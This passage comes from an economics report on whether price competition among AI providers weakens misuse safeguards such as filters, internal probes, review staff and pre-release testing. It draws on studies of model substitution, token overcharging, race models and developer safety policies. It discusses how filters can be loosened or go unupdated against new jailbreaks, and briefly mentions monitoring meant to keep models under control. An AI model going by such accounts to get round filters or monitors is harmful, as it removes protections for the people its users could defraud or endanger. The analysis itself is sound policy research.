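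where *f* is the share of harmless requests that the first check passes on. (Harmless requests make up nearly all traffic.) With a probe at 0.1%, a second filter at 25% and *f* at 5%, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35% of the cost of running the model. The arrangement also causes little delay, because only the suspicious requests have to wait for a second reading.

The savings depend on the cheap check being hard to fool, because the expensive check is never run on what the cheap one lets through. The 2025 experiments used attacks designed against other filters, so they could not show how well the probe would withstand attacks designed to beat it. The 2026 testers attacked a system that included a probe and found that system the most robust of the four.

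A probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which only some providers have. Developers have it, as do hosts that run open-weight models on their own machines. A firm that builds a product on another company's API receives only text, so it has to run a separate model if it wants its own filter.

### Why cheap models are harder to protect cheaply

The cost of a separate filter depends on how much text it reads, whatever the customer pays for the main model. A filter with a hypothetical cost of 5 cents per million input tokens would take up 5% of the model's price at $1 per million input tokens and 25% at $0.20. OpenAI cut Luna's price from $1 to $0.20 in July 2026. The same filter would take up half of the $0.10 that OpenAI charges for Luna's successor.

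Filters are AI models too, so progress that makes models cheaper to run should also make filters cheaper. If both costs fell at the same rate, the filter's share of the price would not change. The share rises when the price falls for another reason, such as a competitor forcing the provider to accept a smaller markup or customers moving to a smaller model. Dangerous requests are no easier to recognise when they are sent to a small model, so the provider may need a filter nearly as big as the model it protects.

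A probe avoids much of this problem because it costs less to run on a smaller model, but it may also be less accurate there. In the 2025 experiments, the retrained layer handled unfamiliar requests well, apparently because it used a large model's internal representation of the text, which holds more information than a small model's.

A weak model is less useful to criminals, so it may need fewer safeguards. This argument is weaker now that cheap models such as Luna are good at science.

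### Fixed costs and small providers

Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue from providers with lower sales. If a testing programme and a small team of specialists cost $5 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $5 billion, but 25% at a host with sales of $20 million.

Small hosts can avoid some of the cost of safeguards. The models they run come with the developer's refusal training, and several large companies give filters away, so hosts don't have to pay to build their own. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, cites Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two filters built on open-weight models from Meta and Google, and NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for adding rules to an AI product.

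A host that uses a free filter still has to pay to run it, which matters most when the host's prices are low, and needs someone to deal with the accounts it flags. A free filter may also be weaker than a private one, because anyone who wants to get past it can download a copy and practise. But since free filters are available, a host cannot give the cost of building one as its reason for having no filter.

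### Quality shading

Quality shading means lowering a quality that the buyer cannot check while keeping the price and description the same. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explained why a seller might cut quality in a closely related case, where a private company runs a prison for the government. The contract sets a price and describes the basic service but cannot cover everything, so the company can, for example, hire cheaper guards, which makes the prison worse without breaching the contract.

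In their model, a manager who puts effort *e* into cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) and lowers the value of the service by *b*(*e*). Write *c*′ and *b*′ for the extra saving and the extra damage from one more dollar of effort. Society would want the manager to stop where

*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1,

because beyond that point another dollar of effort brings less than a dollar of benefit once the damage is counted. The company does not bear the damage, so it stops only where *c*′(*e*) = 1. Each extra dollar of effort saves less than the one before, so the company cuts further than society would want.

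Suppose the manager spends $10,000 on a plan to replace trained guards with untrained ones. The plan saves $50,000 but causes a loss of quality worth $45,000. The company gains $40,000, and society as a whole loses $5,000.

The government in this model is better placed than a customer of an AI provider. It can see that the guards are worse, though it cannot prove this in court. It can also see improvements and offer to pay for them, which gives the company a reason to raise quality as well as lower it. A customer who cannot see misuse safeguards will not notice improvements or offer to pay for them.

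Hart and colleagues also assumed that a cut never does more damage than it saves, not counting the manager's effort. That assumption could easily fail for safeguards. Dismissing a few reviewers might save $500,000 a year and allow a fraud that costs its victims $20 million. Those losses would not make the cut less attractive to the provider, because the victims are strangers to it.

Some spending cuts are not quality shading. Suppose a provider's website says that it monitors its service for misuse. If the provider dismisses half its reviewers and leaves the statement up, it is shading quality rather than deceiving customers, because the statement is still true. If it had promised to review every flagged account and then secretly stopped, it would be deceiving them, which may amount to fraud. If it announced that it was reviewing fewer accounts, it would not be shading quality, because customers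 and critics could respond. If better software let half the reviewers catch as much misuse as before, the cut would be an efficiency gain.

An outsider may find it hard to tell shading from efficiency, because both reduce spending and leave the service looking the same. For example, Anthropic's filters send 5.5% of conversations for a second reading, which is part of an efficient design. Raising the threshold so that only 2% get one would cut the cost of the second reading by nearly two-thirds and let more misuse through, but Anthropic could still truthfully say that a check covers all traffic. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and it would save only about two-thirds of 1%. Because the filters are so cheap, a provider could gain more by cutting staff and testing, or by loosening the filter to win back customers who dislike refusals.

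### Which cuts would customers notice?

| Safeguard | How a provider could cut it | What it would gain | Would an honest customer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Train on fewer harmful requests, or stop updating the training | Lower staff and computing costs, fewer false refusals | Only as fewer refusals |
| Filter | Use a smaller filter, raise its threshold or check only a sample | Less computing per request, fewer false refusals | Only as fewer mistaken blocks |
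| Identity checks | Ask for fewer documents, or barely examine them | Lower staff costs, fewer abandoned sign-ups | Yes, if it asks for fewer documents; otherwise no |
| Monitoring and review | Employ fewer reviewers, or look only at the worst cases | Lower staff costs | No |
| Restricted access | Approve applicants after a lighter check | Lower staff costs, more sales of the strongest model | Applicants might; other customers would not |
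| Testing before release | Give testers days instead of months | Lower staff costs, an earlier launch | No, unless someone discloses it |

A provider can also let a safeguard weaken by doing nothing. People keep finding new jailbreaks, so a filter that nobody updates will stop less misuse each month. The provider saves the cost of the updates without having to decide to lower its standards.

### Hidden cuts in what customers pay for

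Most research on hidden cuts in AI services concerns things that buyers pay for, such as getting the right model and an honest bill. Buyers have a direct interest in these and can test some of them. If sellers still cut corners on these, they may well do so on safeguards too.

Customers pay by the token, but the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider could report four, while the customer sees only the word. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) considered a provider that has to publish the probability of each token, which should expose implausible counts. They wrote a program that found longer but still plausible splits. A provider using it with a small Llama model could overcharge customers by up to 11.2% under the loosest text-generation settings, and by 1.8% and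 0.28% under tighter ones.

Competition can make overreporting tokens more tempting. A dishonest provider could advertise a price per token 10% below its rival's and report 11% more tokens than it used. It would earn about the same from each answer, look cheaper and take the rival's customers. Artola Velasco and colleagues showed that providers have an incentive to overreport, but did not show that any provider does. They proposed charging by the character instead, since customers can count characters themselves.

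A seller can save more by answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without permission, often to customers in countries where the developers do not sell. They sent questions designed to reveal which model was answering, and 11 of 24 model listings failed. Two of the resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled a small open-weight model, GLM-4. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

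Safety behaviour also changed, in both directions. On one set of harmful requests, the resellers' Gemini gave noticeably less harmful answers than Google's, while one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored twice as high for harmfulness as OpenAI's, though both scores were very low. A reseller that swaps models to save money also swaps the refusal training, perhaps without considering it. These are extreme cases, however, because anonymous individuals with little reputation to lose run 15 of the 17 such services that the researchers identified.

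Ordinary hosts of open-weight models also differ from one another. In summer 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the originals and found that 11 produced measurably different text. Hosts can save money by storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, which may make its answers slightly worse. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested hosts that disclosed how many digits they used. The text alone perfectly distinguished two versions of one Qwen model, but the difference was much harder to detect for a DeepSeek model.

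A higher price does not protect the customer. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open-weight models across competing hosts. Prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. More expensive hosts were faster, but the typical correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05. Eleven hosts of one Llama model scored from 40% to 75% on the same mathematics questions. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five points below the best. Some hosts also got worse during the 43-day study without announcing any change.

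Many of these differences are probably mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, investigated complaints about poor results and traced a large share of them to wrong settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It also found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosts. It published a set of tests that take about 15 hours on two servers. When it announced an earlier version of the tests, it noted that customers had "no easy way to check". A host that makes such mistakes by accident still saves money if it skips the work of finding them.

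Hidden substitution is hardest to catch when it is partial. A host might send one request in ten to a cheaper model, and no single answer would reveal it. Honest hosts also vary in their settings, so a test has to allow for that variation. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found that two earlier tests, once adjusted for this variation, missed such a swap entirely with 200 requests. Its own test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the swap in 13 of 16 cases and cost less than $0.16 in API charges. It detected nothing in one case, where the substitute was the same model's previous release served from the developer's own platform, but it had a 69% chance of detecting that release when another company hosted it. The researchers created these swaps themselves, so the results show what a dishonest host could hide but don't measure how many hosts are dishonest.

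None of these studies measured whether a host had cut its misuse safeguards. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists safety measures among the things that differ between hosts of one model, but it measured only price, speed, reliability and similar qualities. Swapping models is also an imperfect comparison for cutting safeguards. Replacing an expensive model with a cheap one can save most of the serving cost, while switching off an efficient filter might save 1%. A dishonest host therefore has more to gain from cheating its customers with a cheaper model than from cutting safeguards, although customers are also more likely to catch the swap.

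### Shortened testing

The clearest evidence that a developer cut safety spending under competitive pressure concerns testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time and resources it spent testing its models for dangerous abilities and other risks (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for the newer o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

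All three articles draw on the same newspaper report, which describes a race to release models sooner and does not mention falling prices. Shorter testing makes the company less likely to find out that a filter or refusal is failing, though it does not itself weaken either one. Customers could not have detected the shorter testing from the finished model, and the public learned of it only because people who knew about it spoke to a reporter.

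More recent decisions suggest the opposite. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups test its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reports that the company also gave up a planned release. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Both companies gave up sales, at least temporarily, during a price war. But these decisions concern their most advanced models, which attract the most attention, and are weak evidence of how any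 company protects a cheap one.

There appears to be no published case of a provider quietly weakening a misuse safeguard to save money. The unannounced changes in refusals that Dai and colleagues detected come closest, but nothing links them to cost. Researchers might well catch a large cut to a filter. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of how models respond to harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores entirely because filters blocked the requests before they reached the model. If either provider switched off its filter, repeating the test would probably show it. A cut to monitoring would be much harder to find, because only the provider knows how many accounts its software flagged and how many of those a person reviewed.

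## When price competition pushes safeguards down

If buyers neither see misuse safeguards nor gain much from them, a provider can cut them, lower its price and win customers from a more careful rival. The rival then has a reason to do the same. But a price war is certain to weaken safeguards only if several other conditions also hold. Even then, providers might keep a cheap filter through a price war when they would drop an expensive one.

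### The premises

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Safeguards cost money.
2. Buyers will not pay extra for them.
3. Rival providers offer similar capability.
4. Buyers switch when another provider is cheaper.
5. Nothing else penalises a provider for leaving safeguards out.

The cost of safeguards is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic cut the computing cost of its weapons filters from about 24% of the cost of running the model to about 1%. Other measures are still expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring OpenAI described in August has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI announced it mainly to keep its own models under control, so it is not strictly a misuse safeguard, but closely monitoring what customers do with a very capable model might cost a similar amount.

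The less a safeguard costs, the less buyers have to pay to keep it. For an efficient filter, the argument that price competition weakens safeguards holds only if buyers are willing to pay almost nothing for the filter. A little altruism or concern for their own reputation would be enough to make the argument fail.

Models at the cheap end of the market are broadly similar in capability. At the top, a developer with a clearly better model can charge a premium, at least until rivals catch up, and use it to pay for safeguards. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers it very uncertain how much of the market "good enough" commodity AI will capture. The larger that share, the more widely price competition could weaken safeguards.

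Programmers can switch models by editing one setting, but not every customer can switch so easily. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci point out in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that AI agents learn a user's preferences and habits, and that a user who switches loses what the agent has learned. Not all buyers look for the lowest price either, since the more expensive hosts of an open-weight model still have customers.

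The last premise is the most doubtful. Drug companies also compete to sell first, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can reject a drug, patients can sue and doctors prefer proven medicines. These forces are weaker for AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) adds that many people in companies care about how their products affect others. It nevertheless analyses companies as if only profit mattered, as a kind of worst case, and warns that treating companies this way can lead them to care only about profit.

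### Underprovision without rivals

Safeguards can be weak even without competition. Suppose one company sold all access to AI models, and a safeguard would cost it $1 million a year and save strangers $20 million. If customers will not pay for the safeguard and the victims cannot sue, the company will leave it out. Economists call this underprovision.

In a race to the bottom, the firms would choose the safeguard if they decided together, but each drops it because the others may drop it. An agreement among the firms could end such a race, but it would not fix underprovision, because there the firms would not want the safeguard even if they could all agree on it.

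Choi and colleagues began with a monopolist for this reason. Their monopolist has a model that may be unsafe and must decide whether to release it now or test it first. Its interest matches society's only if

harm it does not pay for ÷ harm it pays for = buyers' gain ÷ its own profit.

The company's share of the harm must match its share of the benefit. Suppose a safe model would earn it $100 million and give buyers $200 million of value beyond what they paid. The company gets a third of the benefit, so it should pay for a third of any harm. If it expects to pay for only a tenth, it gives the harm too little weight and may release the model too early, even with no competitors.

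The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the two problems separately. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less careful one.

### Two providers and a hidden quality

Zhang and colleagues also used their model of certified reliability to ask when two competing firms would offer reliability. Each firm first decides whether to offer a basic model or a reliable one. The reliable model costs a fixed amount *F* to develop and *c* more to serve each user, and it makes users wait, which lowers its value to them by *ℓ*. A firm with a reliable model can then buy certification. Finally, both firms set their prices.

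As before, *t* measures how strongly users prefer one firm for unrelated reasons. These preferences keep a firm from winning every user with a slightly lower price. When the firms are otherwise equal, *t* is also the markup each can charge.

If a firm buys an amount *x* of certification, at a cost of *kx*²/2, the share of users who understand it is

λ(*x*) = λ₀ + ρ*x*,

where λ₀ is the share who would recognise reliability anyway and ρ measures how much each unit of certification helps. Certification gets more expensive the more a firm buys, so the firm stops at some point. If both firms are reliable, neither buys any, because it would no longer set them apart.

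The outcome depends on the fixed cost, *F*. In the usual case, both firms offer reliable models when *F* is low, and neither does when it is high. In between, one firm sells a reliable premium service and the other stays basic. Sometimes the market could settle with either both firms reliable or both basic, and neither firm would then want to change alone.

At some levels of fixed cost, neither firm builds a reliable model, although society would be better off if one of them did. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose reliability is worth $10 to each user, waiting for the reliable model is a $2 nuisance, the model costs $1 more to serve, and *t* is $10. Only 30% of users recognise reliability, and certification is too expensive to raise that share. On average, users will pay $3 extra for reliability, which exactly offsets the $2 nuisance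 and the $1 cost. A firm that offers the reliable model keeps half the market and earns what it earned before, so it cannot recover its development costs.

But every user of the reliable model gains $7 after the nuisance and the cost, including those who did not recognise its quality. With half the market using it, the gain averages $3.50 per user across the whole market. If development costs less than that per user, society would gain from the reliable model, but no firm will build it.

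The firm could recover more if users were better informed. If 60% of users recognised reliability, and informing them cost nothing, the firm could recover up to $1.05 per user in the market. If all users did, it could recover $2.61. It still could not capture the whole gain, because competition would pass some of it on to users through lower prices.

For misuse safeguards the trap is deeper, because better information would not give most buyers a reason to pay.

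### A worked example without certification

Without certification, the same model gives a simple account of misuse safeguards. Let *b* be what buyers will pay for a safeguard, for whatever reason. The inconvenience *ℓ* now stands for false refusals and identity checks, and *c* is the extra cost of serving each unit. The safeguard's net effect on its owner's competitive position is

*g* = *b* − *ℓ* − *c*.

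(Damages that a firm expects to pay if it leaves the safeguard out would count in favour of having it, and so raise *g*.) If one firm has the safeguard and its rival does not, the protected firm earns

(3*t* + *g*)² / (18*t*)

before fixed costs, for each unit that the two firms sell between them. If neither has the safeguard, each earns *t*/2. Dividing the first amount by the second shows that the protected firm keeps a fraction (1 + *g*/(3*t*))² of its profit. Its market share is 1/2 + *g*/(6*t*). Both results therefore depend on how large *g* is compared with the markup *t*.

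Suppose serving a unit costs 1, buyers will pay nothing for the safeguard, and the safeguard doesn't inconvenience them, so *g* = −*c*. The table compares a 24% overhead, close to that of Anthropic's early filters, with a 1% overhead, close to that of its 2026 system.

| Markup when firms are equal | Overhead of one firm's safeguard | Its price | Its market share | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
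| 0.20 | None | 1.20 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 1% | 1.21 | 49% | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| 0.20 | 24% | 1.36 | 30% | 0.036 | 0.196 |
| 0.05 | None | 1.05 | 50% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 1.06 | 47% | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 24% | No sales | 0% | 0 | 0.190 |

With a starting markup of 0.20, the 24% overhead raises the protected firm's cost from 1.00 to 1.24. If it passed on the whole increase, it would charge 1.44 and lose even more customers, so it charges 1.36 and accepts a markup of 0.12. Its rival can then raise its price from 1.20 to 1.28 and still take 70% of the market, nearly doubling its profit. The 1% overhead reduces the protected firm's profit by only about 3%.

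At a markup of 0.05, the firm with the 24% overhead cannot survive. It loses money at any price below 1.24, and its rival can charge 1.19 and win even the customers who most prefer the firm with safeguards. The profit formula does not apply here because it assumes that both firms keep some customers. In general, if only one firm has safeguards, it loses all its customers once the overhead reaches three times the markup, which here is 15% of serving cost. The firm with the 1% overhead keeps 47% of the market but loses about 13% of its profit.

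The 1% safeguard costs the firm nearly the same amount of money at both markups, 0.0033 at the higher and 0.0032 at the lower. The percentage rises from 3% to 13% because the firm's profit is smaller at the lower markup. A price war does not much increase what a firm gains by dropping a cheap safeguard, but it leaves the firm poorer, and a firm struggling to pay for its next model may care more about the same small saving.

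When safeguards are expensive, however, fiercer competition does increase the temptation to drop them. If both firms have the 24% safeguard and one secretly drops it, that firm's profit rises by 0.096 at the higher markup and by 0.165 at the lower one.

The effect of a price cut on safeguards also depends on its cause. In the example, the price falls from 1.20 to 1.05 because the markup shrinks. It could also fall to 1.05 because better software cut the serving cost from 1 to 0.85, with the markup still at 0.20. A filter that added 1% to the new serving cost would then reduce the firm's profit by slightly less than 3%, so this price cut would not give the firm more reason to drop the filter.

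False refusals can easily hurt a firm's profit more than the cost of the filter does. If a filter adds 0.01 to costs and annoys buyers as much as a price rise of 0.03 would, *g* is −0.04. If only one firm uses the filter, it loses 13% of its profit at the higher markup and 46% at the lower one.

Competition pushes safeguards up if buyers will pay more for a safeguard than it costs them and the firm. With *g* at +0.01, the protected firm's profit rises by 3% at the higher markup and by 14% at the lower one. A safeguard raises profit when *g* is positive and lowers it when *g* is negative, and a thin markup makes either effect larger relative to profit. If business customers insist on safeguards, for example, a price war could make providers more eager to supply them.

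### When both firms pay

If both firms adopt the safeguard, neither has a cost advantage. Each passes the full overhead on to buyers in its price, so its markup stays at *t* and its profit before fixed costs stays at *t*/2. With a markup of 0.20, the price rises from 1.20 to 1.21 for the 1% safeguard and to 1.44 for the 24% one.

So far the problem is underprovision, not a race to the bottom. Two firms that cared only about profit would have no reason to agree on safeguards, because they earn the same with or without them. If safeguards had any fixed cost, the firms would agree to leave them out. They would also leave them out when deciding separately.

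Suppose that each firm's owners would give up 0.002 of profit to have the 1% safeguard, because they do not want to help criminals. If the firms decided together, both would adopt it, since it would cost them nothing. Separately, each would lose about 0.0033 by adopting it alone, so neither would, and the result is a race to the bottom. If the owners would give up 0.005, each firm would adopt the safeguard whatever its rival did. But owners willing to give up only 0.005 would drop the 24% safeguard even if their rival kept it, because dropping it would gain them 0.096, nearly as much as their whole profit.

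Firms race to the bottom when each cares somewhat about outsiders, but not enough to cover the cost of protecting them on its own. As filters get cheaper, a firm doesn't have to care as much about outsiders to keep its filters.

### If some buyers leave

The model assumes that every buyer buys from one of the two firms, however high the price. As a result, when both firms pay for safeguards, their profits do not change and buyers bear the whole cost. The assumption also means that every customer the protected firm loses goes to its rival.

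In practice, some buyers would respond to higher prices by using less AI or running an open-weight model on their own machines, so a safeguard would reduce total sales even if both firms had it. If total use fell by 1% for every 1% rise in price, and markups did not change, the 1% safeguard would reduce each firm's profit by a little under 1%, and the 24% safeguard would reduce it by about a fifth. Firms deciding together would probably still accept the cheap safeguard if they cared at all about misuse, but they might well refuse the expensive one.

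A firm that adds safeguards alone is at a disadvantage even without this assumption, because with higher costs and no extra appeal it will lose profit whether its customers go to a rival or stop buying. The exact figures do depend on the assumption, and on there being only two firms. In the example, the rival raises its own price, which reduces the protecting firm's loss. A firm with many small rivals could not expect them to do this, so a company that hosts open-weight models would probably lose more than the table suggests.

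### Races to be first

Most of the theory about AI competition and safety concerns speed rather than price. In the race Askell and colleagues describe, the first company to develop a system gets the largest reward, and safety work takes time and money that could go into faster development. If one company cuts its safety work to move ahead, its rivals' chances of winning fall, so they cut theirs too. At worst, the companies cut so much that the winner barely benefits. Askell and colleagues concede that this race depends on being first bringing a real advantage, and that later entrants often do better.

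They also compare races with price wars. A price war is a collective action problem too, because the companies would all earn more if none of them cut prices. But it mostly benefits the public. They make an exception for production that harms outsiders, where competition does not lead to the best outcome for society. A price war that weakens misuse safeguards fits this exception, although buyers still get cheaper AI.

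Choi and colleagues extended their monopoly model to two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its model in the first period, or test it and decide in the second. If a firm releases an unsafe model, everyone discovers this and the firm withdraws it, but perhaps only after serious harm. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the later market. This advantage can lead both firms to release early even when both would earn more if they waited.

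The race is more likely when the two models are similar enough that if one is safe, the other probably is too. Getting ahead of a rival benefits a firm only if the rival's model also turns out to be safe, because otherwise the rival will be out of the competition. Fear of missing out can also cause a race when each firm would be content to wait if it were sure the other would.

The same economic model can also produce too little entry. When the firms' AI models are similar and testing reveals little, each firm would like the other to release first and show whether the technology is safe. Both may wait, although they would earn more in total if both released. As the probability that an AI model is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little. When the risk is very high, neither would release in the first period even if they decided together.

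*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In the model, firms split limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

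*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could slow such a race. Its scenario, which is not a forecast, assumes that three competing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a rule that suited the three labs jointly, they would take 69 months. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

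None of these models deals with falling prices. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, came closer by asking what happens when computing power gets cheaper. Two identical firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A lower price lets them buy more for both purposes, but better performance can make a system harder to keep safe. Safety falls only if

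θ > α/β,

where α is how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, β is the same for performance, and θ is how quickly better performance undermines safety. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the firms double both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29%. If θ is 0.5, they rise by about 19%. Cheaper computing power can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, just as the effect of a lower price on safeguards depends on why the price fell.

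### What carries over to price competition

In both races and price wars, a firm that takes precautions alone bears the burden, while others get part of the benefit. A requirement that applies to every firm burdens each one less than taking the same precautions alone would. This may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

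Firms have less selfish reason to be cautious in a price war than in a race to AGI. In models of such a race, a catastrophe destroys the firms too, so each has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down. Misuse of a cheap model mostly harms strangers, and a provider whose customer commits fraud may hardly notice. A price war over misuse safeguards is therefore more likely to leave too little protection, unless the firms care about outsiders or fear that one scandal would hurt the whole industry.

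Timing also differs. A company that loses a race may never catch up, but a provider that loosens a filter today can tighten it next month. Most safeguards also do not delay a release. Testing is the main exception, as OpenAI's hurried tests of o3 suggest, so the argument about speed applies to testing almost unchanged.

Repeated competition leaves some room for restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally placed firms may race forever or may both advance only as fast as safety does, and either outcome can be stable. Patience, faster progress in safety and higher risk all favour restraint. But Gan, reviewing work of this kind, notes that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. A provider can hide a weakened filter from its rivals as easily as from its customers. Its rivals see only the lower price and have to match it without knowing how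 the provider achieved it.

An experiment suggests that the pressure to develop unsafely is greatest on whoever is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whether players chose unsafe development depended on what their opponents did and on whether they were falling behind. The race was short and stylised, and the researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis rather than predicting them. The players also risked only their own payoffs, and people might behave more carefully if their choices endangered others, or less carefully if others bore the losses from their mistakes.

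### What developers promise about rivals

Two leading developers take rivals' behaviour into account in their safety policies. Under its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025 it added that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that real-world risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level, apparently meaning more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

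In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of a particular kind while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 announcement that contains the clause.

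Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, and Anthropic attributed the change partly to "heightened competition", Firstpost reported. The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

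The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the company's reasoning. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet. The policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
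| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
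| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The third commitment would push safeguards up. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic also plans to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and it expects to do so whatever other companies do. Keeping this promise now costs much less because the filters have become more efficient. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it includes no such promise about everyday fraud.

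Neither company's clause mentions price. A rival that charged half OpenAI's prices would not trigger the exception unless it also released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clauses also concern only the most dangerous models. The worked example suggests that price competition does the most damage where markups are thin, which is more likely among hosts of cheap open-weight models.

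OpenAI has also proposed checks that would apply to every leading lab before it builds systems beyond agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and said that its own recent pause had hurt it competitively. It did not specify where the first limit should be or how a lab would pass the check.

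## Evidence from other markets that protect third parties

Four older markets can help test the argument that competition erodes safeguards buyers do not pay for. In vehicle emissions testing, domain name registration and made-to-order DNA, the people at risk are mostly neither buyers nor sellers, as in AI misuse. Airlines provide a contrast because their passengers are themselves at risk.

| Market | Who pays | Whom the safeguard protects | What the buyer can see |
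|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions tests | Car owner | People who breathe the exhaust | Whether the car passed |
| Domain names | Person registering the name | People whom a fake website would defraud | The price and the sign-up checks |
| Made-to-order DNA | Laboratory | Anyone a dangerous pathogen could infect | Questions and delays on its own orders |
| Airlines | Passenger | Mainly passengers and crew | Crashes, but little of the maintenance or training |

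### Vehicle emissions tests

In New York State, licensed private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the fee, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when researchers studied the market. Garages therefore cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

Most garages also do repairs, which are worth far more than the test fee. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, needed over $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and about half of that would have been gross profit. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

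Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 garages. For each garage, they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival was associated with a 0.089 percentage point higher pass rate. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this amounts to about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival within that distance.

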